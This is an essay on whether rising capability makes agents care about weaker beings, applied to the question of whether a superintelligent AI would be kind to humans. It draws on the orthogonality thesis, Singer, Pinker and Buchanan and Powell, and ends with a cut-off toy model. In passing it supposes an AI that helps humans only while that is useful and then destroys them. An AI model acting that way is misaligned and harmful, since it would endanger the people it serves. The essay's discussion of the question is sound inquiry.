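# Does greater capability lead agents to extend moral concern to weaker beings?

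## What the question asks and how it could be answered

The moral circle is the set of beings to whom a person or society gives moral concern. Giving a being moral concern means giving weight to its interests for its own sake, not because it is useful or dangerous. Over the past few centuries, many societies abolished slavery, extended civil rights to people they had excluded, and passed laws against cruelty to animals. They also grew richer, safer and better informed. Some writers on artificial intelligence argue that humans became kinder to the weak as they became more capable, so an AI far more capable than any human would probably be kind to humans.

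The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall wrote in *The Age of Virtuous Machines* that "the reason we have gotten better is mostly because we have gotten smarter", and concluded that AIs stand a good chance of being morally better than people. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, a blog post of March 2023, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson credited education with having "broadened our circles of empathy" and with ending slavery. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, describe an "unspoken assumption" that AI systems grow more moral as they grow more intelligent. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent pessimists about AI, reject this view in *Humans tend to get kinder as they get smarter or wiser*, a page of the online supplement to their book. They grant that some humans improve in this way, but say it looks like "a contingent fact about us".

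### The inference in four steps

The argument has four premises and needs all of them:

1. Human concern for weaker beings has grown.
2. Rising capability caused that growth.
3. The same cause works on behalf of beings that cannot push back, meaning beings that cannot effectively resist, bargain with or punish whoever has power over them.
4. The same cause works in minds unlike human minds.

If all four premises are true, an AI much more capable than humans should tend to have moral concern for humans. Someone who thinks each premise is 80 percent likely, given the ones before it, should put the chance that all four are true at about 41 percent (0.8⁴). This limits how much reassurance they can take from the argument. It is not a forecast of whether AI will be kind, because designers might deliberately build a kind AI whatever history shows.

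It is hard to establish whether moral concern has grown, because people judge the change by their current standards. *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?* (2025), a reply on the Bayesian Investor blog to the economist Scott Sumner, contrasts this with economic progress, which analysts can track through fairly objective measures such as GDP and life expectancy. If changes in the moral circle had merely followed fashion, they would look just as much like progress to people today.

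Even if moral concern has really grown, the causes may not last. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill suggest that liberal values may have spread in a single wave that could easily have gone differently, for instance if Germany had won the Second World War. Or industrial economies may have favoured egalitarian societies, an advantage that could disappear once human labour has no economic value. Or trade and the fear of war may have pushed countries into moral conformity.

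Limiting the question to beings that cannot push back excludes much of the most encouraging evidence. Oppressed groups of people won many of their gains by protesting, striking and building movements, as Forethought points out, and the 200 million or so chickens that humans slaughter each day can do none of this. The relationship between a very advanced AI and humans would presumably be more like that between humans and chickens than that between factory owners and their workers in the past. The Bayesian Investor post draws a related distinction, expressing more than 90 percent confidence that whatever entities dominate the future will cooperate under an ethical system at least as advanced as the present human one, but much less confidence that they will include humans in that cooperation.

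History provides the least evidence about the premise on unfamiliar minds. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) describes human minds as a small, tight cluster in the space of all possible minds. Even people as different as the political theorist Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill would be close neighbours in that space. Slaveholders and abolitionists all came from the same cluster, so a cause of kindness could operate in all humans and still depend on something that humans share and an AI lacks.

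### What "more capable" covers

An agent's capability is its ability to achieve its aims. For a society, this consists of at least wealth, knowledge (including skill at reasoning), security against attack and disaster, and power over others. These have mostly risen together in the modern period, so it is hard to tell which of them caused any widening of moral concern.

Knowledge and wealth can have different effects, though, as the treatment of chickens illustrates. *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?* observes that people seem mostly aware of the ethical objections to factory farming, yet their reactions seem to depend more on cost than on ethical insight. The post also reports its author's impression that greater human intelligence has not made dealings with cats and chickens more ethical, while greater wealth has done so slightly. If that impression is right, people learned why they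 should treat animals better but changed their behaviour because they could afford to, so an agent that gained knowledge but had no spare resources might not improve.

The parts may have opposite effects. Wealth makes restraint less of a sacrifice for the strong, while power over others makes cruelty less risky because the victims lose their means of punishing it. People who forecast superintelligence mainly predict a rise in knowledge and power. Whether such a system would ever have enough resources to make restraint a small sacrifice depends on its goals. Bostrom argues that extra resources would serve almost any goal. Even an AI that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could keep using resources to recheck that it had made them.

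### How moral concern shows itself

Researchers can't observe moral concern directly, so they infer it from four signs: what people say, what the law requires, how people treat weaker beings, and what people will give up for them. These signs can move in opposite directions because different pressures act on each.

People can easily profess moral concern, and they adjust what they say to suit their audience. Questionnaires such as the Moral Expansiveness Scale, which asks people how much moral standing they would grant to various beings, record such statements. *Further thoughts on AI ethics* (2025), a follow-up post on the Bayesian Investor blog, suggests that people sometimes protect animals to signal to other humans that they are cooperative, and that this signal has become more important as people left small towns and dealt more with strangers. Caring for dogs makes a better signal than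 caring for octopuses, partly because a dog can show gratitude.

Laws can change under outside pressure even when attitudes don't. Forethought notes that many countries abolished slave trading and slave owning because Britain pressed them to. Sometimes attitudes change later. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US federal government, when its president reported a divine revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. That case concerns sexual ethics rather than the treatment of the weak, but it shows that rules can change before the attitudes we might expect to drive the change.

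How agents actually treat weaker beings depends heavily on technology and prices. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, and by 2025 it accounted for the slaughter of more than 70 billion land animals a year. A country's citizens can report growing fondness for animals in surveys, tighten cruelty laws, and still confine many more animals than their grandparents did because meat has become cheap. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?* argued that humans may well spend more than a millionth of their resources on animal rights but spend far more on "animal wrongs", so one can infer little from their kindness without also knowing how much harm they do. Sincere concern can also lead to doubtful treatment. *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?* gives the example of children, whose freedom to wander has shrunk over recent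 decades as parents, like zookeepers, put safety ahead of happiness.

Willingness to make sacrifices comes closest to meeting the definition of moral concern, but it is often weaker than the other signs. Many people believe they should give to charity but don't. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would yield about $800 billion a year at a 5 percent return. Forethought estimates that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 percent of that income.

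For humans living beside a superintelligence, its treatment of them would matter most. But good treatment is weak evidence of concern when it requires little sacrifice from the stronger party or is useful to it. Bostrom describes an AI whose only final goal, the thing it wants for its own sake, is to calculate the decimals of pi. It might promote human welfare while that brought it more decimals, then destroy humans as soon as doing so would bring more. Restraint is better evidence when the stronger party has to give up something it wants, because this helps to separate concern from convenience.

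### Individuals, societies and kinds of mind

The claim that capability goes with kindness can be about individuals within one society, societies over time, or different kinds of mind. Hall discusses all three. Among individuals, Hall notes that criminality falls as IQ rises. Among nations, Hall cites a 2006 World Bank survey that put wealth per person at $439,063 in high-income countries and $7,532 in low-income ones. About four fifths of the high-income figure was intangible wealth, such as education and the rule of law. Hall then extends the argument to machines.

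A relation between groups need not hold between individuals, and assuming that it does is called the ecological fallacy. The reverse inference is no safer. For example, according to the World Values Survey, which Forethought cites, societies shift from "survival" values towards "self-expression" values as they industrialise and then move into a knowledge economy. But personal wealth today barely correlates with the share of it that people give away, and within rich countries the correlation may even be negative. Growing rich might change a society through its schools, laws and mass movements without making its richest members more generous.

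Greater capability could also go with greater moral concern among individuals but not among countries. Aaronson argues that most academics who became Nazis were mediocrities, resentful of first-rate colleagues who despised Hitler. Even if he is right about individuals, Germany in 1933 was one of the most scientifically accomplished countries in the world, and its learning did not prevent the atrocities that followed.

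Evidence about kinds of mind is the scarcest. Researchers can compare species, or cite the single cells whose cooperation gave rise to multicellular life, but cooperation between cells is very different from concern for the weak. Language models are a new source of evidence because they are non-human systems that can discuss ethics and act on instructions. However, developers train them on human writing, so they are not independent of the human case. A model that shows concern for animals may have learned it from that writing.

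### What is possible and what is likely

Debates about the inference usually turn to the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named in the 2012 paper. According to the thesis, "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go together with "more or less any final goal". Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean general skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. "More or less" allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is compatible with the view that intelligence helps with ethics. Leonard Dung (2024) finds it plausible that smarter people reason better about morality, but still defends the thesis in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* because an agent can know which goals are moral without adopting them.

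Moral convergence is the rival idea that agents come to share moral values, including concern for the weak, as they become more capable. Forethought sets a demanding standard for it, requiring that the convergence be widespread and accurate and that it motivate people to act. Agreement alone would not be enough to protect humans. A piece on the Oxford University Press blog (2015) raises the possibility that superintelligences will converge on correct values and discover that humans do not matter.

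The orthogonality thesis is the claim that for almost any level of intelligence and almost any final goal, some possible agent has both. If it is true, intelligence alone does not guarantee kindness. Most forecasts about AI are about how likely a highly intelligent system is to care about humans if engineers build it by the methods they actually use. The thesis is compatible with that probability being 99 percent or 1 percent.

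*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people start from the modest claim that an unfriendly superintelligence is possible and end up asserting that one is likely. Some even conclude that intelligence and goals are statistically independent, so that knowing how intelligent an agent is would reveal nothing about what it wants. According to the post, arguments for possibility have almost no bearing on likelihood. In an informal poll, 14 of 16 respondents took the orthogonality thesis to imply no relationship between intelligence and goals, or only an extremely weak one. When the author reworded the question, 10 of 13 chose options about mere possibility. The samples are tiny and the wording affected the answers, but the results suggest that the confusion is real.

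In *Orthogonality Thesis*, a reference page on the AI Alignment Forum, Yudkowsky says the thesis is about which designs are possible, not what anyone will want to build. He is arguing against the "inevitablist", who thinks that any paperclip-making AI would reflect, find its goal stupid and come to value all sapient life. Aaronson accepts that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser could exist, so he is not quite an inevitablist. But he rejects what he calls the "practically-relevant version" of the thesis, because he expects that it takes effort to separate intelligence from good goals. Yudkowsky also defines a strong form of the thesis, which holds that an agent with a strange goal need be no more complicated or defective than the goal itself requires. The two disagree about this strong form and about how likely a superintelligence is to have good goals.

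Other critics also doubt that intelligence and goals are separate. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the separation unrealistic, since evolved intelligence is tied to what an organism needs to survive. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a post of April 2026, predicts that competition will favour agents that value intelligence itself, which is "neither human morality nor paperclips". On these accounts, intelligence could strongly shape an agent's goals without making it care about weaker beings, including humans.

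Evidence that humans have grown kinder can help estimate how likely AIs are to be kind, though it can't settle which minds are possible. Even for that estimate, it is relevant only as far as the AIs that people build resemble humans in whatever respect produced the kindness. An imaginary paperclip maximiser illustrates a possible mind, so it doesn't refute a forecast about the minds people will build. Another participant in the LessWrong discussion argued for narrowing the question from all possible minds to the ones developers are likely to make first, which learn from human language and then from human feedback. That participant thought this training makes an AI that is at least slightly nice more likely, but did not think it makes a fully aligned one the default.

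## The view that reasoning widens moral concern

One explanation for the growth of the moral circle is that as people learn more and reason better, they find it harder to defend caring only about themselves and their own kind. If so, knowledge matters more for this growth than wealth or security, and its spread should help even those who cannot resist mistreatment. The historian W. E. H. Lecky, the naturalist Charles Darwin, the philosopher Peter Singer and the psychologist Steven Pinker each developed a version of this idea.

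### Lecky and Darwin

In *History of European Morals* (1869), Lecky wrote that people's benevolent feelings at first "embrace merely the family", then spread to a class, a nation, a coalition of nations, all of humanity and finally animals. He thought moral standards differed between ages, and he refused to call a Roman who approved of gladiatorial shows a criminal. But he thought the direction of improvement stayed the same, since nobody who wanted to become a better person tried to become crueller.

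Lecky attributed the widening of moral concern to imagination. He argued that people pity suffering only when they can picture it, so a single well-known prisoner facing execution may move them more than an earthquake on another continent. Education helps them picture the lives of other classes and nations, and reading exercises the imagination. Lecky expected this to reduce the cruelty that comes from callousness, but he thought vengeful cruelty had declined because courts had taken over punishment from the people who had been wronged.

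Darwin gave reasoning a more definite role in *The Descent of Man* (1871). Among animals, he wrote, social feelings extend only to members of "the same association". When small human tribes merged into nations, "the simplest reason would tell each individual" to extend sympathy to fellow citizens he had never met. After that, Darwin saw "only an artificial barrier" between a person's sympathies and the rest of humanity, though he admitted that differences in appearance and habits kept that barrier in place for a long time. Kindness to animals came last, and he attributed it more to feeling than to reasoning. He thought it arose as people's sympathies grew more tender and spread more widely. A few people practised it first, the young learned it from them, and it eventually spread through public opinion.

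### Singer's argument

Singer (1981), in *The Expanding Circle*, tried to show that reasoning could extend people's moral concern from their families to all humanity and to animals. He printed Lecky's passage at the front of the book. He started with altruism in the biological sense, which is behaviour that benefits another at some loss to oneself. Animals show kin altruism when they help relatives, who share their genes. They show reciprocal altruism when they help those who help them and turn against cheats. Early humans inherited both tendencies, and neither gave them much reason to help a stranger.

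Once people could speak and reason, they had to justify their conduct to one another to get along. A dog can growl at one stranger and wag its tail at another without explaining itself. But if a woman takes nuts that another member of her tribe has gathered, and insists that nobody may take hers, the others can ask her what the difference is. "It benefits me" will not satisfy them. She needs a disinterested reason, one that the whole group could accept and that would apply to anyone in her position. A warrior who claims a larger share because of his skill in battle must grant the same share to any equally good fighter, and accept less when his own skill declines. Singer admits that this reconstruction is speculative, since "ideas leave no fossils".

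Once people argue like this, my interests get no special weight within the group just because they are mine. The same reasoning then applies between groups. If I can't justify an act just by saying that it benefits me and not you, I can't consistently justify it just by saying that it benefits my society and not yours. Plato went part of the way. He argued that Greeks at war should not enslave other Greeks or destroy their houses, but he allowed them to do both to non-Greeks. Even that was an advance on the previous century, when a tombstone praised a soldier for killing seven men and for having brought sorrow to no one.

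Singer then applies the argument to species. He thinks it is as arbitrary to ignore a being's interests because of its species as because of its race, so the circle should include every being that can feel pleasure or pain. He claims that similar interests deserve equal weight, so a mouse's pain counts as much as a similar human pain. This doesn't commit him to valuing a mouse's life as much as a human's, because humans have plans and an interest in education that mice lack. He stops at sentience because nothing we do can matter to a being that feels nothing, and he says that imagining oneself in the place of a tree "yields a perfect blank".

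People may follow an argument to a conclusion that goes against their interests because they can't tell in advance where it will lead. Singer compares reasoning to an escalator that leads "upward and out of sight". The philosopher Thomas Hobbes is said to have opened Euclid at the 47th theorem, sworn that it was impossible, and then traced the proof back until he had to accept it. The first people to count by cutting notches in sticks didn't know that counting would lead to square roots and calculus.

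The comparison also gives Singer an answer to the puzzle of why natural selection hasn't eliminated costly kindness to strangers who will never repay it. If seeing the case for such kindness takes the same ability as finding food and avoiding danger, selection can't remove the kindness without damaging those survival skills. This answer depends on the two being hard to separate, and Singer concedes that evolution would have separated them if it could easily have done so.

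He cites versions of the golden rule in Jewish, Christian, Confucian and Hindu teaching as evidence. He argues that it would be odd for separate cultures to arrive at such a similar principle if ethics were only an instinct to help relatives and allies. This is suggestive, but accepting the rule does not settle whom it covers. Leviticus, for example, commands people to love their neighbours but also permits them to keep foreigners as slaves for life.

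### Pinker's moral Flynn effect

Pinker took up the escalator in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), a history of the decline of violence. *Swords into Syllogisms*, a review of the book in The New Atlantis, lists the escalator as one of five historical forces Pinker credits for the decline, alongside commerce, cosmopolitanism, "feminization" and the state's power to deter violence.

Pinker's main addition was a way to measure the escalator's progress. IQ test scores rose greatly during the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect, and some of the largest gains came in abstract reasoning. On a question about what dogs and rabbits have in common, a person used to abstract categories says that both are mammals, while a more practical thinker might say that dogs hunt rabbits. Pinker credits schooling with much of the change. He thinks it also helped people to imagine being someone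 of another sex or race, and to apply a principle such as human equality without making an exception for their own group. He called the result a "moral Flynn effect" and described the idea as "not crazy". *Are We Becoming Morally Smarter?*, an article in the magazine Reason, goes further and treats the effect as real, especially for moral reasoning about people outside one's own circle.

The timing fits only part of the history. Britain abolished its slave trade in 1807, long before the gains that Pinker cites, and factory farming spread during the same century as those gains. Also, sorting things into abstract categories helps someone see Black and white people as members of one species, but it can equally help them build a theory of separate and unequal races.

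In the short article *Taming the devil within us*, Pinker argues that growing intelligence has made the world more peaceful. He cites the European homicide rate, which fell from about 40 per 100,000 people a year in the fourteenth century to 1.3 at the end of the twentieth. Courts and police could explain much of that fall, and murder victims are often neighbours or relatives, who were already inside the killer's moral circle. A recent restatement of the case by Pinker and Marian Tupy covers longer lives, better nutrition, less poverty and fewer violent deaths, according to Why Evolution Is True's *Pinker and Tupy tout worldwide progress, espouse an objective morality* (2026). These are large gains in welfare, but like the fall in homicide, they are only indirect evidence about whom people care for.

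### Who can demand a justification

In Singer's story, the woman with the nuts has to give reasons because the rest of the tribe can challenge her, which foreigners, slaves and animals usually can't do. Singer raises this objection himself. Members of a group often do better by ignoring outsiders, so having to justify their conduct to the group might even discourage them from giving outsiders equal weight.

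Singer replies that the habit of disinterested thinking outgrows the purpose it first served. His example is inheritance law. In many parts of Europe, foreigners could not inherit property, and the authorities seized what a foreigner left at death. France's revolutionary assembly abolished this rule in 1790 as contrary to human brotherhood. Within a few years the Napoleonic Code limited the new right to citizens of countries that gave foreigners the same right in return, and France dropped that condition in 1819. Singer takes this as a case of a principle outlasting a narrower, reciprocal bargain. But the foreigners had governments that could retaliate and business that France might want, so the case is little evidence about beings with nothing to offer. It fits equally well with the view of Robert Wright, who explains much of the same history by people's growing need for one another.

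Singer's other example, from the economist Gunnar Myrdal's *An American Dilemma* (1944), is better. Myrdal studied American race relations, mostly before the Second World War. He found that when white Americans argued about race in public, one side or the other regularly appealed to principles covering all human beings, because everyone shared those principles. People with narrower views found them harder to defend and were sometimes embarrassed by the conflict. This pressure on narrower views came well before the civil rights victories of the 1960s. Still, Black Americans lived in the same country, spoke the same language and could appeal to the country's founding principles themselves, while animals depend on humans to argue for them.

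### Finding a relevant difference

The consistency argument rules out only the claim that an interest counts for more simply because it is mine or ours. Someone whose beliefs conflict can resolve the conflict by caring about more beings, but it is usually easier to find some difference that seems to justify excluding them.

Aristotle, one of the most able reasoners in history, argued in the *Politics* that some people are slaves by nature, because they can follow reasoning but can't deliberate for themselves, and so are better off under a master. In the first half of the nineteenth century, the Philadelphia physician Samuel Morton measured the capacity of human skulls and ranked races by the results, and defenders of American slavery used his work. Like the warrior's claim to extra nuts, these arguments are disinterested in form, since they apply to anyone with the supposed trait. Singer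 notes that customs which oppress women or the poor can also be impartial in form, and that the victims often accept them as proper. If people can use reasoning to excuse such treatment as well as to object to it, those who reason better may just produce more convincing excuses.

Psychological research gives this worry some support. Jonathan Haidt asked people about a brother and sister who have sex once, using two forms of contraception, and come to no harm. Most condemned it, citing reasons such as the risk to a child. When reminded that the story ruled those reasons out, many still said they just knew it was wrong. Haidt concludes that moral reasoning mostly comes after the judgement and defends it. In his 2011 afterword, Singer responds by citing the psychologist Paul Bloom, who notes that babies as young as three months prefer faces of the race most familiar to them. Yet many adults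 choose to support laws against racial discrimination, which Bloom thinks involves reasoning. The two findings are compatible, because people might reason mostly to defend their judgements but occasionally change their minds, and those changes could accumulate into a large shift over several generations.

Singer's principle also limits which differences can count. Even if Aristotle had been right that some people could not deliberate, a whip would hurt them just as much, so their pain would deserve the same weight. And many of the differences people cited turned out not to exist. Myrdal observed that false beliefs survived more easily when science was less developed and fewer people were educated. This suggests that the spread of knowledge can widen moral concern by removing excuses that rest on factual errors.

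Reasoning does less to widen moral concern when the difference between groups is real. Foreigners are not fellow citizens, for example, and many people feel sure that this matters. Singer (2004), in *Outsiders*, replies that thinkers in other times and places felt just as sure that they had special duties to their own race or religion. The strength of an intuition therefore can't settle the question, although this doesn't prove that citizenship is irrelevant.

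In *Enlightenment Wars*, Pinker answers critics who blame the Enlightenment for racism and slavery. He says that both are as old as civilisation, and that people first singled them out as moral evils and tried to get rid of them during the Enlightenment. This fairly answers the charge that reasoning created exclusion. But defenders of slavery also reasoned, so the view that reasoning widens moral concern needs evidence that argument did those excluded more good than harm overall.

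Singer has since given up part of his case. In 1981 he argued that any rival to equal consideration is either a mere preference, to be weighed along with everyone else's, or a claim about a mysterious moral reality. In the 2011 afterword he writes, "I no longer believe that this argument succeeds." The claim that a person's interests are no more important than anyone else's is a moral one, unlike the factual observation that they are one set among many. If no moral claims are true, this one is just another preference. Singer now leans towards the view that some moral principles are objectively true. Michael Huemer uses the historical trend as evidence for that view.

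### Where the first concern comes from

Consistency can extend concern for others only in an agent that already has some. A parent who cares about her own children may find it inconsistent to care less about other children, but an agent that cares about nobody has no such inconsistency to discover. This is close to David Hume's point that reason serves desires and cannot create them. Singer partly accepts this point, granting that a person could consistently pursue only self-interest and use ethical talk to impress others.

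But Singer thinks tools can change the purposes of the people who use them. People built cars to get to places and then began going for drives on Sunday afternoons. Similarly, people may start reasoning impartially to justify themselves and then find that they prefer to act on their conclusions. Singer cites the psychologist Leon Festinger, who held that people act to relieve the discomfort of inconsistency, much as they eat to relieve hunger. Festinger also recognised that people can get relief by adopting a convenient belief or by losing interest in the subject. Singer argues that most people have too much sympathy for others, and too many ties to their community, to live comfortably as consistent hypocrites. That may well be true of humans, but the argument relies on sympathy and social ties as well as reasoning. When Singer suggests that beings in a remote galaxy would also tend towards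 impartiality, he specifies that they are "rational, social beings".

Blood donation illustrates how much reasoning affects what people do. British donors received no payment and never met the patients they helped. When the social researcher Richard Titmuss asked thousands of them why they first gave, fewer than 2 percent offered a self-interested reason. So people do make sacrifices for strangers who can't repay them. Yet 94 percent of the population did not give blood, and Singer acknowledges that many of them reasoned at least as well as the donors. He concludes that reasoning has a stronger effect on the principles a society adopts in public than on what its members do individually.

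Singer's later belief in objective moral reasons does not close this gap. Someone about to spend a month on a remote island has a reason to see a dentist about an early toothache, even if she feels no desire to go. Similarly, he thinks, a person can have a reason to give to the poor and remain unmoved by it. He asks whether this makes his position a "Pyrrhic victory". It considerably weakens the position as an explanation of history, because people who recognise a reason to treat the weak better may carry on as before.

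### What to expect if the view is right

If reasoning widens moral concern, people should show more concern for weaker beings as knowledge and reasoning improve, even when those beings have gained no power, the strong lose something by the change, and people are no richer or safer than before. Public principles should usually change before private conduct. Better-educated people should tend to change before their neighbours, which can be tested with studies of ethicists and of cognitive ability. Excuses for mistreatment that depend on factual mistakes should disappear first.

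The view would be less plausible if a society learned much more about the suffering of a powerless group, found no good answer to the moral objections, and went on treating the group as badly as before. A more modest version holds that reasoning extends concern only among creatures that already have some sympathy, and only when somebody speaks up for the excluded. That version could still be true despite a few such cases.

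## The view that wealth and security make wide concern affordable

A second explanation of the historical trend is that modern life improved people's circumstances more than their reasoning. People who are hungry or afraid may sympathise with outsiders, and accept the arguments for treating them better, yet do little about it. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell develop this idea in the most detail in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018). They call a morality inclusivist if it gives moral standing to outsiders, and exclusivist if it reserves that standing for members of the group. They think humans can develop either kind, but that the inclusivist kind rarely spreads without wealth, health and physical safety.

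### Hostility as a conditional trait

Some species of water flea grow spines and a helmet only if they detect chemical traces of predators while developing. The armour slows a flea down and uses energy, so growing it in safe water would be a waste. Biologists call a trait adaptively plastic if evolution has shaped it to develop differently in different environments.

Buchanan and Powell think that exclusivist morality is plastic in this way. In prehistory, strangers might attack, compete for scarce food or carry diseases to which the group had no resistance. Newcomers might take a share of the food without contributing, and there were no markets or courts to make dealing with them safer. But groups that always avoided strangers missed chances to trade, marry and form military alliances. People who were hostile only when they saw signs of danger would have done better than people who were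 always hostile. Buchanan and Powell describe the mechanism as a toggle, but add that a dial may be a better comparison because moralities can be more or less inclusive.

Unlike fleas, people also learn about threats from one another. This helps them avoid dangers they haven't experienced, but it also lets false alarms spread. Evolution may also have biased people towards suspicion, because mistaking a dangerous stranger for a harmless one could be fatal, while mistaking a harmless stranger for a dangerous one only meant a lost opportunity. Buchanan and Powell cite work by the philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie on how people generalise about other groups. After hearing of one outsider's violence, people tend to expect violence from the whole group, but they don't generalise from an outsider's good deeds.

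From this model they draw three hypotheses:

- Inclusivist morality is a "luxury good", meaning that it is likely to be widespread and stable only where people have overcome the harsh conditions of prehistory.
- Gains in inclusion can erode if those conditions return, or if enough people believe that they have returned.
- Ordinary biases and bad sources of information can make people believe this when it is false, especially if powerful people benefit from the belief.

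Buchanan and Powell think good conditions are necessary but not sufficient for large and lasting gains. Britain around 1800 was richer and safer than it had ever been, but it also had high literacy, freedom of expression and a government that responded to public opinion. Old moral habits can also outlast the conditions that produced them. Many settlers of the American South came from herding peoples who had used a reputation for violence to deter thieves in lawless country. Their descendants kept much of this honour culture long after they had police.

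### How leaders can undo the gains

Leaders who want to make people hostile to outsiders can start conflicts that cause real scarcity and danger, or persuade people that they are already in danger. In Buchanan and Powell's account, the leaders of fascist Italy, Nazi Germany and militarist Japan did both. They believed that nations were locked in a struggle for survival and that each had to control its own raw materials. By acting on this belief, they wrecked the institutions that had helped countries cooperate and made the world more like the one they had imagined.

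Nazi officials also narrowed moral principles that people already held. A manual instructed schoolteachers to teach the golden rule but to make clear that it applied only to "racial comrades".

The eugenics movement of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries is a more troubling case for the view that prosperity protects the weak. Eugenicists wanted to stop people they considered unfit from having children. They compared these people to vermin and sewage, calculated what their descendants would cost the public, and warned that civilisation would collapse if they kept multiplying. The movement flourished in some of the richest and best-educated countries, and many of its victims were poor or disabled people who threatened nobody. Buchanan and Powell can explain this as a false alarm. But if false alarms can do this in rich countries, wealth protects the weak much less than the phrase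 "luxury good" might suggest.

### The evidence for the luxury-good hypothesis

Buchanan and Powell point out that widespread condemnation of slavery and legal protection for animals roughly coincided with the great rise in productivity that began in Britain and western Europe in the mid-eighteenth century. This is weak evidence, because literacy, trade and the power of governments were growing too. They also cite studies showing that xenophobia tends to increase in severe economic downturns, that people in war zones and failed states trust outsiders less, and that outbreaks of diseases such as Ebola lead to harsh policies towards foreigners. These studies are more convincing because attitudes changed within a few years of the change in conditions. Still, they mainly show that danger makes people more hostile, and people confine billions of chickens despite feeling safe and never having feared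 them.

Chimpanzees and bonobos, our closest relatives, provide another comparison. Chimpanzees compete for scattered food and often raid and kill members of neighbouring groups. Bonobos have plentiful food and live fairly peacefully with their neighbours. However, Buchanan and Powell think bonobos became peaceful through natural selection after they split from chimpanzees. If so, the comparison shows that plentiful food can produce a gentler species over many generations, but not that individuals become gentler when their own lives improve.

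Experiments give more direct evidence about humans. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money with a stranger, and both get nothing if the stranger refuses. Joseph Henrich and colleagues found that people from societies with well-developed markets made the stranger much fairer offers. A player might make a fair offer only to avoid a refusal, but the philosopher Hanno Sauer writes in *Butchering Benevolence* (2019) that people in market societies are also among the most generous in the dictator game, where the stranger can't refuse. This is some evidence about how people treat those who can't push back, but it doesn't separate the effect of wealth from the effect of regular practice in dealing with strangers.

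The vegetarian traditions of Jains, Hindus and Buddhists look like a counterexample to the luxury-good hypothesis, since they arose in societies far poorer than modern Europe. Buchanan and Powell reply that only some members of these religions practised vegetarianism, and that they may have done so to escape the cycle of reincarnation rather than for the animals' sake. This reply seems too dismissive, because an early Jain scripture, the *Acaranga Sutra*, gives all creatures' dislike of pain as a reason not to harm them. The hypothesis is about which moralities become widespread and stable, so it can allow for such cases, but they show that people can develop deep concern for animals without being rich.

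### Security and changing values

Buchanan and Powell's *Reply to Comments* (2019) responds to critics, one of whom had complained that they made too little use of social science data. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel have collected much of the relevant data. Inglehart argued that people most value whatever is scarce, and that their basic values mostly reflect the conditions in which they grew up. Someone who went hungry as a child may put economic security first for life, even after becoming comfortable. So a society's values should change slowly, as younger generations replace older ones, and lag decades behind its wealth.

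In *Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy* (2005), Inglehart and Welzel used this idea to explain the shift from survival to self-expression values. They argued that people who take survival for granted become more tolerant and trusting. The seventh wave of the World Values Survey (2017–2022) broadly fits this pattern. The Nordic countries score very high on self-expression values, and Egypt and Jordan score low. But wealth is only part of the explanation. South Korea is rich but scores well below the Nordic countries, and formerly communist countries tend to score lower than others with similar incomes.

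These surveys mostly measure attitudes towards people who can speak for themselves. Welzel's index of "emancipative values", for example, covers sexual equality, freedom of speech, personal choices such as divorce, and independence in children. In *Freedom Rising* (2013), Welzel argues that people come to value freedoms as they gain the means to use them. That could explain why prosperous people support rights that they and others like them can exercise, but not why they would care about farm animals.

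Inglehart, Mansoor Moaddel and Mark Tessler studied a case of extreme insecurity in *Xenophobia and In-Group Solidarity in Iraq* (2006). They found that Iraqis surveyed after the 2003 invasion were more hostile to foreigners than people in any of the more than 80 other societies with comparable data. This fits the theory, but a foreign army had just occupied the country, so Iraqis had more specific reasons than insecurity to resent foreigners.

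The economist Benjamin Friedman, in *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005), thinks rising living standards matter more for tolerance than high ones. People judge how well they are doing by comparing themselves with their own past and with other people. When most people are better off than they used to be, they worry less about staying ahead of others and find it easier to accept newcomers and minorities. On this account, a rich country whose economy stagnates could become less tolerant than a poorer one that is growing. Friedman acknowledges that the United States in the 1930s is an exception, because Americans responded to the Depression largely by expanding help for the poor.

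In his 1993 lecture "Human Rights, Rationality, and Sentimentality", the philosopher Richard Rorty argued that people need security before they can sympathize with others. He thought that sad stories about particular people had done more for human rights than philosophical arguments had. But he believed people can respond to such stories only if they feel safe enough to imagine someone else's life, and if their self-respect doesn't depend on being different from the person in the story. Rorty accepted that the weak may therefore have to wait until the strong are comfortable enough to notice them. His account, unlike Welzel's, could extend to animals, because a story can make people pity a creature that has nothing to offer them.

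### Illustration: when an agent starts paying to protect others

A simple model with invented numbers helps to separate what wealth can do from what it can't. Suppose an agent has wealth *Y* and can buy an amount *g* of protection for weaker beings at a price of *p* per unit. It keeps *Y* − *pg* for itself, and it chooses *g* to maximise

ln(*Y* − *pg*) + *a* ln(1 + *g*)

The number *a* is the weight the agent gives to protecting others. Because of the logarithms, each extra unit of wealth or protection is worth less to the agent than the one before.

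The first small amount of protection brings the agent a benefit of *a* per unit and a loss of *p*/*Y* per unit. The agent therefore starts buying only when *a* > *p*/*Y*, that is, when *Y* > *p*/*a*. Above that threshold, it buys *g* = (*aY* − *p*) / (*p*(1 + *a*)).

| Weight on others (*a*) | Price (*p*) | Wealth (*Y*) | Protection bought (*g*) | Share of wealth spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 50 | 0 | 0% |
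| 0.01 | 1 | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.01 | 1 | 200 | 1.0 | 0.5% |
| 0.01 | 1 | 1,000 | 8.9 | 0.9% |
| 0.01 | 1 | 10,000 | 98.0 | 1.0% |
| 0 | 1 | any | 0 | 0% |
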